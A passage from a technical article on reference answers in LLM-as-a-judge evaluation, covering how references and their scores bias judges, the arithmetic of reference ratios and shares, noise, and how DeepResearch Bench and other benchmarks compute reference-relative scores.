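Ignoring an obviously false reference is harmless if the user wants to know whether an answer is true. Ignoring a reference does harm when it is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, for example after a change in the law. In the test used by Krumdick and colleagues, judges made the opposite mistake and followed wrong references, rejecting correct answers. The altered references looked plausible and often concerned hard questions, and judges only occasionally noticed the error and overruled them. Together, the two studies suggest that judges are most likely to follow a wrong reference when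 they can't tell that it is wrong, which is also when they most need a correct one.

### References from the judge's own model family

When a judge writes its own reference, any mistake in it becomes part of the grading standard. In the pairwise version of the test by Krumdick and colleagues, giving GPT-4o its own answer as the reference lowered its agreement with the annotators from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't answer. On questions it could answer, agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

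When the same model writes the reference and the candidate answer, both can contain the same mistake, and the judge then takes the match as confirmation. The judges in this study accepted incorrect answers more often when they had written those answers. This self-preference was stronger when they used their own references than when they had no reference, while human references reduced it.

Different models from one family probably share some mistakes too, because developers often train them on similar data. The experiment didn't test this, since each judge used only its own answers. But the risk is a reason to take the reference from a model whose developer made neither the judge nor, ideally, the candidates.

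### The score attached to the reference

A prompt can also state what score the reference answer deserves. Li, Dou and colleagues (*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) became interested in this while grading a financial advice assistant. After they added one example of an answer worth 4 points, the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

One study tested how a reference answer affects a judge's scores, using two datasets with human scores from 1 to 5, BiGGen Bench and FLASK. Both datasets included a reference answer worth 5 for each request. Language models wrote additional reference answers to match the descriptions of scores 1 to 4. Five judges then graded the same answers, either with no reference or with one of these references and its score.

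When the reference answer was labelled with a score from 1 to 4, several judges tended to give the candidates scores close to that one, especially DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models. The experiment can't show whether the label or the text caused this, because both changed together. Testing the label alone would mean showing the same text with different scores.

Full-mark references didn't draw scores towards 5 in the same way, and they gave the best or nearly the best agreement with human scores. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench was 0.567 without a reference and 0.605 with a full-mark reference. On FLASK, it was 0.553 without a reference and 0.634 with one. The comparison is rough because the figures with a reference also used a majority vote over three calls.

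Even a full-mark reference changed 35% to 49% of the scores given without one, depending on the judge and dataset. For GPT-4o, it changed about 46% of scores on both datasets, while reordering the score descriptions or replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals changed 16% to 25%. The higher correlations suggest that many of the changes made by the reference were corrections. But scores given with and without a reference aren't comparable, so anyone who adds references to a benchmark partway through has to regrade the earlier answers.

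Labelling the reference with the maximum score also means that a better answer can't score higher than the reference. To avoid this limit, the same judge can score the reference, and the answer's score can then be divided by the reference's score. This works only if the reference scores below the maximum.

### Writing and checking a reference

Krumdick and colleagues recommend that people at least verify references, even if a model writes them. Their professionals needed about an hour to write, revise and check each finance question with its answer, and checking a finished draft should usually take less. The results for GPT-4o's verified answers suggest that this shortcut loses little accuracy. However, GPT-4o answered 32% of the finance questions incorrectly, and an expert would have to correct or rewrite those drafts.

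A reference answer's reasoning has to be checked as well as its result. The researchers reviewed the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found faults in 15. Some had the wrong final answer, and others reached the right answer by invalid steps. A judge that compares a candidate's working with such a reference could mark down a sound solution.

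Someone also has to check whether the reference is complete. Since reference-based judges wrongly reject far more answers than they wrongly accept, an expert with limited time should read a sample of the rejected answers first. If a rejected answer is good, the expert can add its approach to the reference or supply a second reference. For essays and advice, a list of required facts and a separate rubric may work better than a single reference answer, because they leave the wording and structure open.

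Before a full run, a user can test the judge on answers whose quality is known. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, has its judges grade three controls for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts of the case. The first should receive a high score and the other two low ones. If the solution to a different case scores well, the judge is probably rewarding legal style. A high score for the reference solution is weaker evidence that the judge grades well, because the judge has the same text in its prompt and may only be recognising the match.

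These controls don't include good answers that differ from the reference, so the test set needs some too. Where references are too expensive to write for every question, Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a judge without them. If the references change many verdicts, and people who mark the same sample agree with the changes, the judge isn't ready to grade the remaining questions without references.

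## The arithmetic of dividing by the reference's score

A harsh judge should mark down the reference answer as well as the candidate, so comparing the two scores might cancel the harshness. If c is the candidate's score and r is the score the same judge gives the reference, the usual comparisons are the reference ratio c/r, the reference share c/(c + r) and the difference c − r. For example, one judge gives the candidate a 6 and the reference an 8. The table shows how each comparison changes with two harsher judges.

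| Comparison | Original scores: 6 and 8 | All scores multiplied by 0.9: 5.4 and 7.2 | 1 subtracted from all scores: 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.714 |
| Reference share | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.417 |
| Difference | −2 | −1.8 | −2 |

The ratio and the share stay the same when a severe judge multiplies every score by the same factor, and the difference stays the same when the judge subtracts the same number from every score. Score compression changes all three. For example, a judge that halves every answer's distance from 10 would turn a 6 and an 8 into an 8 and a 9, which raises the ratio from 0.75 to 0.889 and shrinks the difference from −2 to −1.

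Some evidence suggests that judges differ by fixed offsets, which would favour subtracting the reference's score over dividing by it. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) had five judges score the work of two kinds of agent team on 43 products. Where the judges' absolute scores agreed poorly, the paper attributes the disagreement mainly to offsets between judges, which disappear when one team's score is subtracted from the other's.

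A judge's scores show which of two answers is better more reliably than they show by how much. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed 480 answers that GPT-4.1-nano had scored, using GPT-5's scores as the standard. The judge gave exactly 0.85 out of 1 to 61% of the answers, and its scores correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.39. Yet when the judge scored two answers differently, GPT-5's scores ranked them the same way 73.6% of the time. On 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt, the judge gave tied scores to 23 pairs and chose correctly in 22 of the other 26. With such a judge, a reference ratio of exactly 1 often means only that both answers got the usual 0.85.

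### Where the scale starts

Relabelling a scale of 1 to 10 as 0 to 9 takes 1 off every score without changing the judgments, but it lowers the ratio in the example from 0.75 to 0.714. Temperature ratios also depend on the scale, since 20 °C is twice 10 °C as a number, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio has a fixed meaning only if zero means none of the quality being measured, and nobody has shown that a judge's scale has such a zero.

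The effect can be large. The table places a candidate 60% of the way up the scale and a reference 80% of the way up, on four different ranges:

| Range | Candidate | Reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 1 to 10 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 0.78 |
| 3 to 15 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 0.81 |
| −5 to 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

The difference is 20% of the scale's length in every row.

Subtracting the minimum before dividing would make the four ratios equal, but it assumes that the lowest score means no quality. It also assumes that judges use every range in the same way, and Kim and colleagues found that they don't. Even after conversion to a common scale, 9.4% of the Arena-Hard scores from the range 3 to 15 differed by more than 10 points from those on the range 0 to 5, as did 27.7% of the scores on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. Across all ranges, such shifts were more common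 on tasks that call for judgment (19.9%) than on tasks with a checkable answer (11.8%).

*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found another sign of this with ranges of equal width, such as 0 to 4, 1 to 5 and 2 to 6. The Qwen2.5 models' scores generally correlated best with human ratings on 1 to 5, while Llama 3.1 8B's correlated best on 3 to 7. If the judges had only shifted their scores to fit each range, the correlation would have been the same on all of them. Reference ratios from different scales therefore aren't comparable, even after subtracting each scale's minimum.

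### When division reduces noise

The reference's score has errors of its own, so dividing by it can make the result noisier. Let C and R be the average scores that the judge would give the candidate and the reference, and let u and v be the relative errors in one pair of scores:

c = C × (1 + u) and r = R × (1 + v)

If the errors are small, dividing gives approximately:

c/r ≈ (C/R) × (1 + u − v)

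The typical size of a relative error is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. With ρ for the correlation between the two errors, the variance of u − v gives:

(CV of the ratio)² ≈ CVc² + CVr² − 2 × ρ × CVc × CVr

Division reduces relative noise only if this is smaller than CVc², the candidate's own noise. That requires:

ρ > CVr / (2 × CVc)

When the two scores are equally noisy in relative terms, the correlation has to exceed one half. The same threshold applies to the difference c − r when the two standard deviations are equal.

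Yagubyan's repeated scores give a rough idea of the sizes involved. One of the two sets of answers averaged 9.4 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.6, which is a CV of about 6.4%. If the candidate's and the reference's scores each had this CV, the noise in the ratio would depend on ρ as follows:

| Correlation of the errors | CV of the ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% |
| 0.22 | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% |
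| 0.9 | 2.9% |

The threshold also depends on how good the candidate is. If both scores have the same standard deviation in points, the threshold is C/(2R), half the ratio of the candidate's average score to the reference's. If the candidate averages 4 and the reference averages 8, division reduces the noise when the correlation is above 0.25. With a candidate averaging 8 and a reference averaging 4, the threshold is 1, so division can't reduce the noise.

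### Which errors the two scores share

When the judge scores the two answers in separate calls, the random errors are independent, so dividing by a fresh reference score increases the repeat variance. But the judge's severity affects both scores, so whether division or subtraction helps depends on how large the shared errors are compared with the independent ones.

Sunkavalli's figures for the Brazilian essays allow a rough estimate of the effect of subtraction. Judge severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in grades, and judges' errors on particular essays and random error together accounted for 22.1%. If a judge's errors on two essays share only the judge's severity, their correlation is 16.7 / (16.7 + 22.1) = 0.43, just below the threshold. For a single grade from a randomly chosen judge, subtracting the same judge's grade for a reference essay would raise the error variance from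 38.8% to 44.2% of the total variance.

The result reverses when the judge grades several essays, each with its own reference, because averaging reduces the errors on individual essays but not the judge's severity. For an average over ten essays, the error variance would be 16.7 + 2.2 = 18.9 without subtraction and 4.4 with it. This matters when scores come from different judges. If one judge grades all the candidates with the same prompt, its severity shifts all their scores equally and can't affect their order.

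No study appears to have measured ρ for numerical scores of a candidate and a reference. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) provides the nearest measurement, from yes-or-no verdicts on 1,106 attempts at web tasks by four AI agents, which experts had labelled as successes or failures. The errors that the 15 automatic evaluators made on two agents' attempts at the same task had a median correlation of 0.22. If errors in numerical scores were similarly correlated, dividing by the reference's score would add noise. However, this correlation measures only how errors vary from task to task, so it leaves out any constant severity.

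Subtraction also removes real variation that the two answers share. In the same data, the median correlation between the evaluators' verdicts and the experts' labels was 0.62 for single attempts and 0.46 for differences between two agents. The agents tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so subtracting one result from the other cancelled much of what the evaluators had judged correctly.

A judge's errors may also differ between strong and weak answers. All 15 evaluators accepted failed attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. They accepted failures by Llama 3.3, the weakest, less often. Using the strongest agent as the reference would therefore make the weakest one look worse than it is.

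If the errors are only weakly correlated, a smaller correction works better than full subtraction:

adjusted score = c − b × (r − the reference's usual score)

Here the usual score is an average over many calls, and the best value of b is ρ times the candidate's standard deviation divided by the reference's. That value leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original error variance. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.22, it would remove only about 5% of the variance, which would rarely justify the extra call. Full subtraction would increase the variance by 56%.

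No published experiment appears to have compared divided and undivided scores with the rest of the procedure unchanged. Preferences between two answers to the same question can't show whether dividing improves the scores, because dividing both by the same number doesn't change their order.

### Scoring both answers in one call

Scoring the candidate and the reference in one call could raise ρ, because the judge then applies one reading of the criteria to both answers. A strict justification, for example, may lower both scores. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores research reports this way because judges in preliminary tests gave uniformly high scores to reports seen alone.

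But a shared prompt also lets each answer influence the other's score. Beside an excellent reference, a decent candidate may score lower than it would alone, and the reference may score higher. If this contrast lowers the candidate's score from 6 to 5.5 and raises the reference's from 8 to 8.5, the ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.647. These errors go in opposite directions, so contrast that varies from call to call would lower ρ.

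Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how much a model's decision about one item depends on the other items in the prompt. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded harmful comments and short student answers in batches of 25. Putting the same items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions, while renaming the items or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%. For four larger models, new batches changed 6% to 15%. One model marked a correct student answer as correct when grading it alone, but as partly correct in two of three batches.

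Both the other texts and the verdicts already written influenced the next verdict. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts changed 9% to 26%. Grading each batch in nine different orders and taking the majority verdict removed less than half of the changes between batches. On star ratings for reviews, an easier task, new batches changed fewer than 4% of decisions.

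A prompt with one candidate and one reference puts far fewer other answers beside each candidate, so these percentages may not apply. Averaging the scores from both orders would reduce the effect of order but not the contrast, because the candidate appears beside the same reference each time. A user can check for contrast by scoring a sample of candidates both alone and beside the reference. If weak candidates lose more points than strong ones when the reference is present, the shared prompt has changed the spacing between scores as well as their level.

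### The smaller spread of the reference share

The share contains the same information as the ratio, because a ratio of q gives a share of q/(1 + q). A rise in the ratio from 1.0 to 1.1 moves the share only from 0.500 to 0.524.

When the two scores are nearly equal, both real changes and noise are about a quarter as large in the share as in the ratio. In the Yagubyan example with independent errors, the ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.09, nearly as large as a real improvement of 0.1. The share's standard deviation is only about 0.023, but the same improvement raises the share by only 0.024. The share's smaller variation between runs is therefore not evidence that the judge is more consistent.

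The compression also makes shares easy to misread. A share of 0.45 means the candidate scored 82% as much as the reference, and a candidate that scored 90% as much would have a share of 0.474. Du and colleagues note that the best systems' scores lie close together and compare scores of 45 and 50 to human scores of 90 and 100, but doubling a share doesn't give the ratio of the candidate's score to the reference's.

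The share does have two advantages. With positive scores it always lies between 0 and 1, so a single question can't produce a very large value. It is also symmetric in the two answers, so swapping them turns a share of 0.4 into 0.6.

### The order of averaging

A benchmark has many questions, and the result depends on whether one divides before or after averaging. Take two questions:

| Question | Candidate | Reference | Ratio | Share |
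|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.200 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 1.125 | 0.433 |

The mean ratio of 1.125 suggests that the candidate is better, but the ratio of the totals (10/12 = 0.833) and the mean share (below 0.5) both suggest that it is worse.

The mean ratio can give contradictory results. If the candidate's scores divided by the reference's are 2 and 0.25, their mean is 1.125. Dividing the reference's scores by the candidate's instead gives 0.5 and 4, with a mean of 2.25. Each answerer appears better than the other because a ratio can rise without limit when the numerator is larger but can fall only to 0 when it is smaller. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this contradiction. Converted back to a ratio, the average is √(2 × 0.25) = 0.707 for the candidate over the reference and the reciprocal, 1.414, for the reference over the candidate.

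The ratio of totals is a weighted mean of the separate ratios, with the reference's scores as weights. Question 2 counts twice as much as question 1 because the reference scored 8 on it instead of 4. The weighting keeps small denominators from dominating, but gives more weight to questions that the reference answers well. The mean share weights all questions equally. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) states that it computes a share for each task and then averages over tasks. Without such a statement, readers can't tell which of these quantities a published figure is.

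### Low reference scores and caps

An error in the reference's score changes the ratio more when that score is low. If the candidate scores 6, reference scores of 7, 8 and 9 give ratios of 0.86, 0.75 and 0.67, while reference scores of 1, 2 and 3 give ratios of 6, 3 and 2. On a scale that includes 0, the ratio is undefined if the reference scores 0.

Noise in the denominator also pushes the average ratio up. Suppose an answer scores 6 and the reference should score 2, but the judge gives the reference a 1 half of the time and a 3 the other half. The ratio then averages 4 instead of 3. For small independent errors, the average is too high by a factor of about 1 + CVr². The CV of 6.4% from Yagubyan's scores adds only 0.4%, but a standard deviation of 0.6 around an average of 2 (a CV of 30%) adds 9%. Averaging the reference's score over several calls before dividing reduces this bias, but averaging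 the ratios over more questions doesn't remove it.

Li ran into the same problem with a different denominator. To correct the judges' success rates for new versions of coding agents, Li divided by a measure of how well each judge had distinguished successes from failures on the previous version. The average error in comparing two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, partly because the division magnified errors that differed between versions. In 24.6% of the resampled data sets, at least one denominator was zero or negative, which left the result undefined.

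Some users cap the ratio at 1, replacing any higher result with 1. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) did this in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They trained models to show a particular flaw, then divided each trained model's MT-Bench score by the original model's to check that it had otherwise stayed as capable. The cap suits their purpose because they wanted to detect damage, and a model that scored higher than the original was not damaged.

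A capped ratio has two faults as a general measure of quality. It gives the same score to a candidate that slightly beats the reference and one that beats it easily. It also turns random error into a penalty, because the cap lowers ratios above 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged. If a candidate exactly as good as the reference has ratios with a standard deviation of 0.09, capping each one lowers their average from about 1 to 0.964. Capping only the final average reduces this penalty. For example, ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 average 0.9 if each is capped first, and 1.0 if only the average is capped.

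The top of the scale also caps the ratio. On a 10-point scale, the highest possible ratio is 1.25 if the reference scores 8, but only about 1.05 if it scores 9.5. Because judges' scores cluster near the top, a strong reference leaves almost no room to measure a better answer. A user who expects candidates to beat the reference needs a weaker reference or a direct comparison.

### Scoring the reference again or storing its score

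A user can score the reference once and reuse the number, or score it again with every candidate. Dividing by a stored number doesn't change the relative variance of the candidate's score across repeats. Any error in the stored number carries into every later ratio for that question, but it affects all candidates alike and can't change their order.

Scoring the reference again each time adds new noise, which can change how the candidates rank. Suppose candidate A scores 8 in a run where the reference scores 9, and candidate B scores 7.5 in a run where the reference scores 8. A's ratio is 0.89 and B's is 0.94, so B ranks higher despite its lower score.

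A stored reference score goes out of date when the judge changes. If a provider updates the model and the new version gives scores that are all 0.9 times the old ones, the candidate's 6 becomes a 5.4. Dividing this by the stored 8 gives 0.675, which makes the candidate look worse than before. If the new version also scores the reference again, the reference gets 7.2 and the ratio is still 0.75.

Scoring the reference several times and storing the average largely avoids both problems, as long as the user repeats this whenever the judge, the prompt or the scale changes. In the Yagubyan example, averaging nine scores cuts the CV of the reference value from 6.4% to 2.1%. The error in a single ratio is then about 6.8%, compared with 9.1% when the ratio uses a single fresh reference score. The candidate's score alone has an error of 6.4%.

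Scoring a fixed reference repeatedly shows whether the judge has changed, but as Li points out, it can't reveal errors that only new texts provoke. The reference might get an 8 every month while the judge increasingly overrates a new model's answers because of their style.

A stored score can also go into the prompt. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, the judge saw an answer to a different question, along with the score that a single earlier call had given it. With a bad answer as the example, the judge picked the best of four answers 73.8% of the time, up from 71.7%. A good example gave 72.4%. When the researchers averaged eight ratings per answer, the bad example made almost no difference (81.7% compared with 81.5%). Dividing all four scores by the example's score could not have produced the 2.1-point gain from the bad example, because it would not have changed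 which answer ranked first.

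## Reference ratios in published benchmarks

### Vicuna and LLaVA-Bench

Researchers were already dividing one chatbot's score by another's in March 2023. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) presented a chatbot made by training Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and reported that it achieved more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The models are now out of date, but the figures still show how much an answer's score can depend on the other answer shown with it.

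The test had 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as roleplay, estimation, coding and mathematics. GPT-4 saw Vicuna's answer and a rival's in the same prompt and scored both out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The researchers then added up the scores for each pairing:

| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total divided by rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
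| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 1.35 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 1.21 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 0.92 |

The last row gives the 92% that the group reported. But Vicuna's total ranged from 638 to 704, presumably for the same 80 answers. Random error of the size Yagubyan measured would typically move the total by only about 5 points. Contrast with the rival's answers is a more likely cause, because Vicuna scored lower beside the two strong rivals than beside the two weak ones. With 704 points against ChatGPT's 693, Vicuna would have reached 102%.

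The ratio also makes the chatbots look closer than the question-by-question ratings do. Vicuna had 92% of ChatGPT's total, but GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer higher on 55% of the questions. Alpaca had 83% of Vicuna's total, although GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer higher on more than 90% of the questions. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics. The MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues grew out of this work.

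*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) used a similar ratio for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Its benchmark, LLaVA-Bench, has a set of 90 questions about 30 photographs and a second, harder set. A text-only GPT-4, which couldn't see the images, wrote the reference answers from correct information about their contents. On the harder set, LLaVA reached 67.3% of the reference's score overall and 81.7% on complex-reasoning questions. The ratio doesn't separate points lost by misreading the images from points lost through weaker reasoning or writing.

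### How DeepResearch Bench scores a report

DeepResearch Bench, by Du and colleagues, grades long reports that AI systems write after searching the web. Experienced specialists wrote its 100 tasks, which cover 22 fields and are split evenly between Chinese and English.

Before grading, a judge model prepares a marking scheme for each task. It divides the weight among four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It does this several times, and the software averages the weights. The judge then writes specific criteria for each dimension and gives each criterion a weight. The benchmark stores the results, so the same criteria apply to every system on a given task.

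To grade a report, the software first strips out the citation formatting, because it can distort the judge's scores. It then puts the task, the candidate report, a reference report and all the criteria into one prompt, and the judge scores both reports on every criterion. Showing the two reports together addresses a problem that *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) also found: when a judge saw reports one at a time, its scores often tied or ranked them in the wrong order, even when they clearly differed in quality.

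Finally, the software combines the criterion scores into a score for each dimension and the dimension scores into a total. An invented example:

| Dimension | Weight | Candidate | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 7 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.4 | 6 | 8 |
| Instruction following | 0.2 | 8 | 9 |
| Readability | 0.1 | 9 | 6 |
| Weighted total | | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The published score is the reference share times 100, which here is 100 × 7.0 / 15.0 = 46.7. If all four dimensions had the same weight, the totals would be 7.5 and 7.75, and the score would be 49.2. The weights matter here because the candidate is better than the reference on one dimension and worse on the others.

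Dividing a score by 100 minus that score recovers an approximate reference ratio. In the 2025 results, Gemini Deep Research scored 48.88 (a ratio of about 0.96), OpenAI Deep Research 46.98 (0.89), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with web search 40.67 (0.69). Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the lowest score, 28.48 (0.40).

These ratios are approximate because each published score is an average over tasks. For example, shares of 0.30 and 0.50 average 0.40, which converts to a ratio of 0.67, but converting each share first gives an average ratio of 0.71. The error is smaller when the shares are similar, and would be about 0.01 for shares with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

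### Gemini as reference and judge

Du and colleagues used reports from the April 2025 version of Gemini Deep Research as references and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini Deep Research was also the highest-scoring candidate, so the references, the judge and the top candidate all came from Google.

Using the same product as both candidate and reference provides a useful check. Two sets of reports from one product should be about equally good, so the candidate should score close to 50, and it scored 48.88. A strong preference for one position in the prompt would have moved the score further from 50. The small gap could come from a weak position effect, the selection of good reports as references, or an update to the product. Du and colleagues say they can't confirm whether Google changed it while they were collecting the references.

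This check can't detect a general preference for Gemini's writing, because such a preference would raise the scores of the Gemini candidate and the Gemini reference together. The candidate would stay near 50, and every other system's share would fall. A judge that uses the reference as a checklist would also favour systems that research and organise a topic the way Gemini does.

On other benchmarks, the effect of a judge sharing a model family with the model it scores varies. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants go beyond what the user asked for, GPT-5.5 led the next-best model on one type of task by 25.5 percentage points when GPT-5.4 was the judge. The lead shrank to 8.2 points when Claude Opus 4.7 was the judge and 5.0 when Kimi K2.6 was. But *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark of website building, found no consistent advantage for models judged by their own family. A judge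 from the same family scored Gemini 3.5 Flash 1.43 points higher than the other judges' average, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.31 lower and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.68 lower.

### The change of judge in 2026

In May 2026, Du and colleagues replaced the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google was about to retire it. They chose GPT-5.5 after comparing three newer models' ratings with human ratings, and put the new judge's scores on a separate leaderboard. They also changed how the software cleans very long reports.

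The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* reproduces the new leaderboard as it stood on September 14, 2026. The leaderboard still used the April 2025 Gemini reports as references. The table compares the leaderboard's scores with two sets of scores from the old judge, one from the original paper and one that Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) published in *FS-Researcher* before the change.

| System | Original paper, Gemini judge | *FS-Researcher*, Gemini judge | September 2026, GPT-5.5 judge |
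|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.88 | 49.71 | 49.98 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 46.45 | 47.84 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | – | 43.05 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.24 | – | 41.22 |

All four systems kept their places, and their scores rose by 0.8 to 1.1 points from the original paper to the new leaderboard. Gemini gained the most, even though the judge had changed from a Gemini model to an OpenAI one. This is evidence against strong self-preference in the old judge. The *FS-Researcher* scores suggest the opposite, since OpenAI gained 1.39 points between those and the new leaderboard, and Gemini only 0.27. Du and colleagues had moved from a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the released model in July 2025, which may explain why the two sets of Gemini-judged scores differ. All three columns use references written by Gemini, so testing whether these favour Gemini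 would require references from another product.

Scores from the two judges can't be compared to within about a point. LongCat's developers tested a newer Gemini Deep Research, which runs on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the GPT-5.5 judge gave it 50.21. That is 1.33 points higher than the 48.88 in the original paper, but only 0.23 higher than the old product's score from the GPT-5.5 judge.

Changing the judge can also reorder systems. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranked research systems on 20 tasks with its own method, which combines separate scores with pairwise comparisons. The rankings by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of only 0.40, while GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model produced the same ranking. Both comparisons are rough because they cover few tasks and systems.

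### Scores above 50

In the original results, no system scored above 50. By September 2026, ten of the fourteen systems on the new leaderboard did. The table shows the leader and the four newer systems that LongCat's developers tested, one of them their own:

| System | Overall | Approximate ratio | Insight | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch | 55.99 | 1.27 | 56.77 | 53.27 |
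| LongCat-DeepResearch | 55.25 | 1.23 | 56.48 | 49.96 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 54.95 | 1.22 | 55.82 | 51.51 |
| Claude Research (Claude Opus 5) | 53.43 | 1.15 | 53.87 | 51.35 |
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 50.21 | 1.01 | 50.73 | 49.28 |

The new judge isn't the reason why systems now exceed 50. With the Gemini judge, *FS-Researcher* had already reached 53.94 using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

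A score above 50 means that, on average, the judge gave the candidate a higher total than the old Gemini report, though the candidate need not be better in every respect. For example, LongCat's reports scored well above the references on insight but about the same on readability, and its developers acknowledge that the reports can be long, dense or repetitive.

Each further increase in the ratio adds less to the score. An increase of 0.1 adds 4.8 points for a system at 0.4 but only 1.9 points at 1.27. The top of the judge's scale also limits the score. On a 10-point scale, even a perfect candidate scores only 55.6 if the reference gets 8, and the leader could reach 55.99 only if the references averaged no more than about 7.9. Strong candidates may have lowered the references' scores, as ChatGPT's answers seem to have lowered Vicuna's.

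Large differences between scores above 50 still seem informative. The four newer systems rank in the same order on ResearchRubrics (79.8, 74.2, 72.9 and 64.9), which grades reports against expert-written criteria and uses no reference report. Small differences are less informative. LongCat's lead of 0.30 over ChatGPT on DeepResearch Bench is smaller than the shifts caused by changing the judge, and the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* doesn't treat it as statistically significant.

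Wu and colleagues tested whether DeepResearch Bench scores rise when a report gets better. They took 40 reports and made a better, a worse and an equally good version of each. Human reviewers confirmed the direction of each change. The researchers then scored every version with the DeepResearch Bench method and counted differences of less than about 0.3 points as ties. The method correctly classified 30% of the improvements, 50% of the deteriorations and 44% of the equivalent versions, while guessing would get about a third right.

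Their own method recognised 80% of the improvements but only 48% of the deteriorations. They chose each method's threshold for ties on the same data, so these figures are probably a little too favourable to both methods. Only 6 of the 40 tasks came from DeepResearch Bench, so the result is better evidence about the scoring method than about the benchmark's own references. It suggests that the scoring method is better suited to comparing very different systems than to detecting a moderate improvement in one.

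### Benchmarks capped at a reference

Some benchmarks give no credit for beating the reference. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) studied what this hides, using tasks with a measured result such as a program's speed. One of its benchmarks was ALE-Bench, where 145 models took part in 40 programming contests.

The ten best models fell into three statistically distinct groups by contest score. Scoring each model only on whether it matched the median human contestant left all ten tied, although nearly half of all runs beat that contestant. Giving partial credit for results below the human level didn't separate the models, but giving credit for results above it restored all three groups.

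The cap did less harm on benchmarks where few runs beat the reference. Likewise, capping the ratio at 1 would have hidden little in the first DeepResearch Bench results, when every system averaged below 50, but in September 2026 it would have made most systems on the leaderboard look equal. The reference share avoids this because it can rise above 50.

The evidence applies only partly to reports scored by a judge. Dong and colleagues note that their approach doesn't cover work graded with rubrics, which has no measured quantity to score. A speed ratio of 2 means that a program runs twice as fast as the reference, but a report with a score ratio of 1.27 may be better than its reference or may only suit the judge's taste.

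### Ageing references

By September 2026, the reference reports were 17 months old. Keeping them fixed lets users compare new systems with old ones, as long as the judge also stays the same. But some of their facts may no longer be true. A judge that relies on an outdated reference could give a lower score to a report with newer, correct facts, and readers can't tell from the published scores how often this happens.

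The references also no longer show the judge what the best reports look like. Stronger references would fix that but lower every score. If the new references were as good as ChatGPT's 2026 reports, a score of 50 would fall to about 45 and the leader's 55.99 to about 51. This conversion is rough, because Vicuna's total changed by as much as 10% depending on which answers were graded alongside it. Reliable scores would require regrading the old reports alongside the new references.

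Regrading a few systems might be enough to link the old and new scales. When Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an older half and a harder new half, rerunning three models linked the halves almost as accurately as rerunning all the earlier models. They recommend dating each reference and replacing it if too many results reach the top of the scale. A much higher pass-or-fail standard, matching the contest winner, worked badly because 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every task.

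Dong and colleagues also use a weak baseline alongside the reference. For quantities without a natural zero, they compute:

position = (candidate − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

A judge's ratings have no natural zero, so the reference ratio (the candidate's score divided by the reference's) changes if a harsher judge subtracts 1 from every score. The candidate's position between the baseline and the reference does not. If the baseline gets a 4, the candidate a 6 and the reference an 8, the position is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 whether the harsher judge subtracts 1 from each score or multiplies each by 0.9. However, the position is noisier than the ratio. An error of 0.6 in the candidate's score moves the position by 0.15 but the ratio by only 0.075, and errors in the baseline's score also affect the position.

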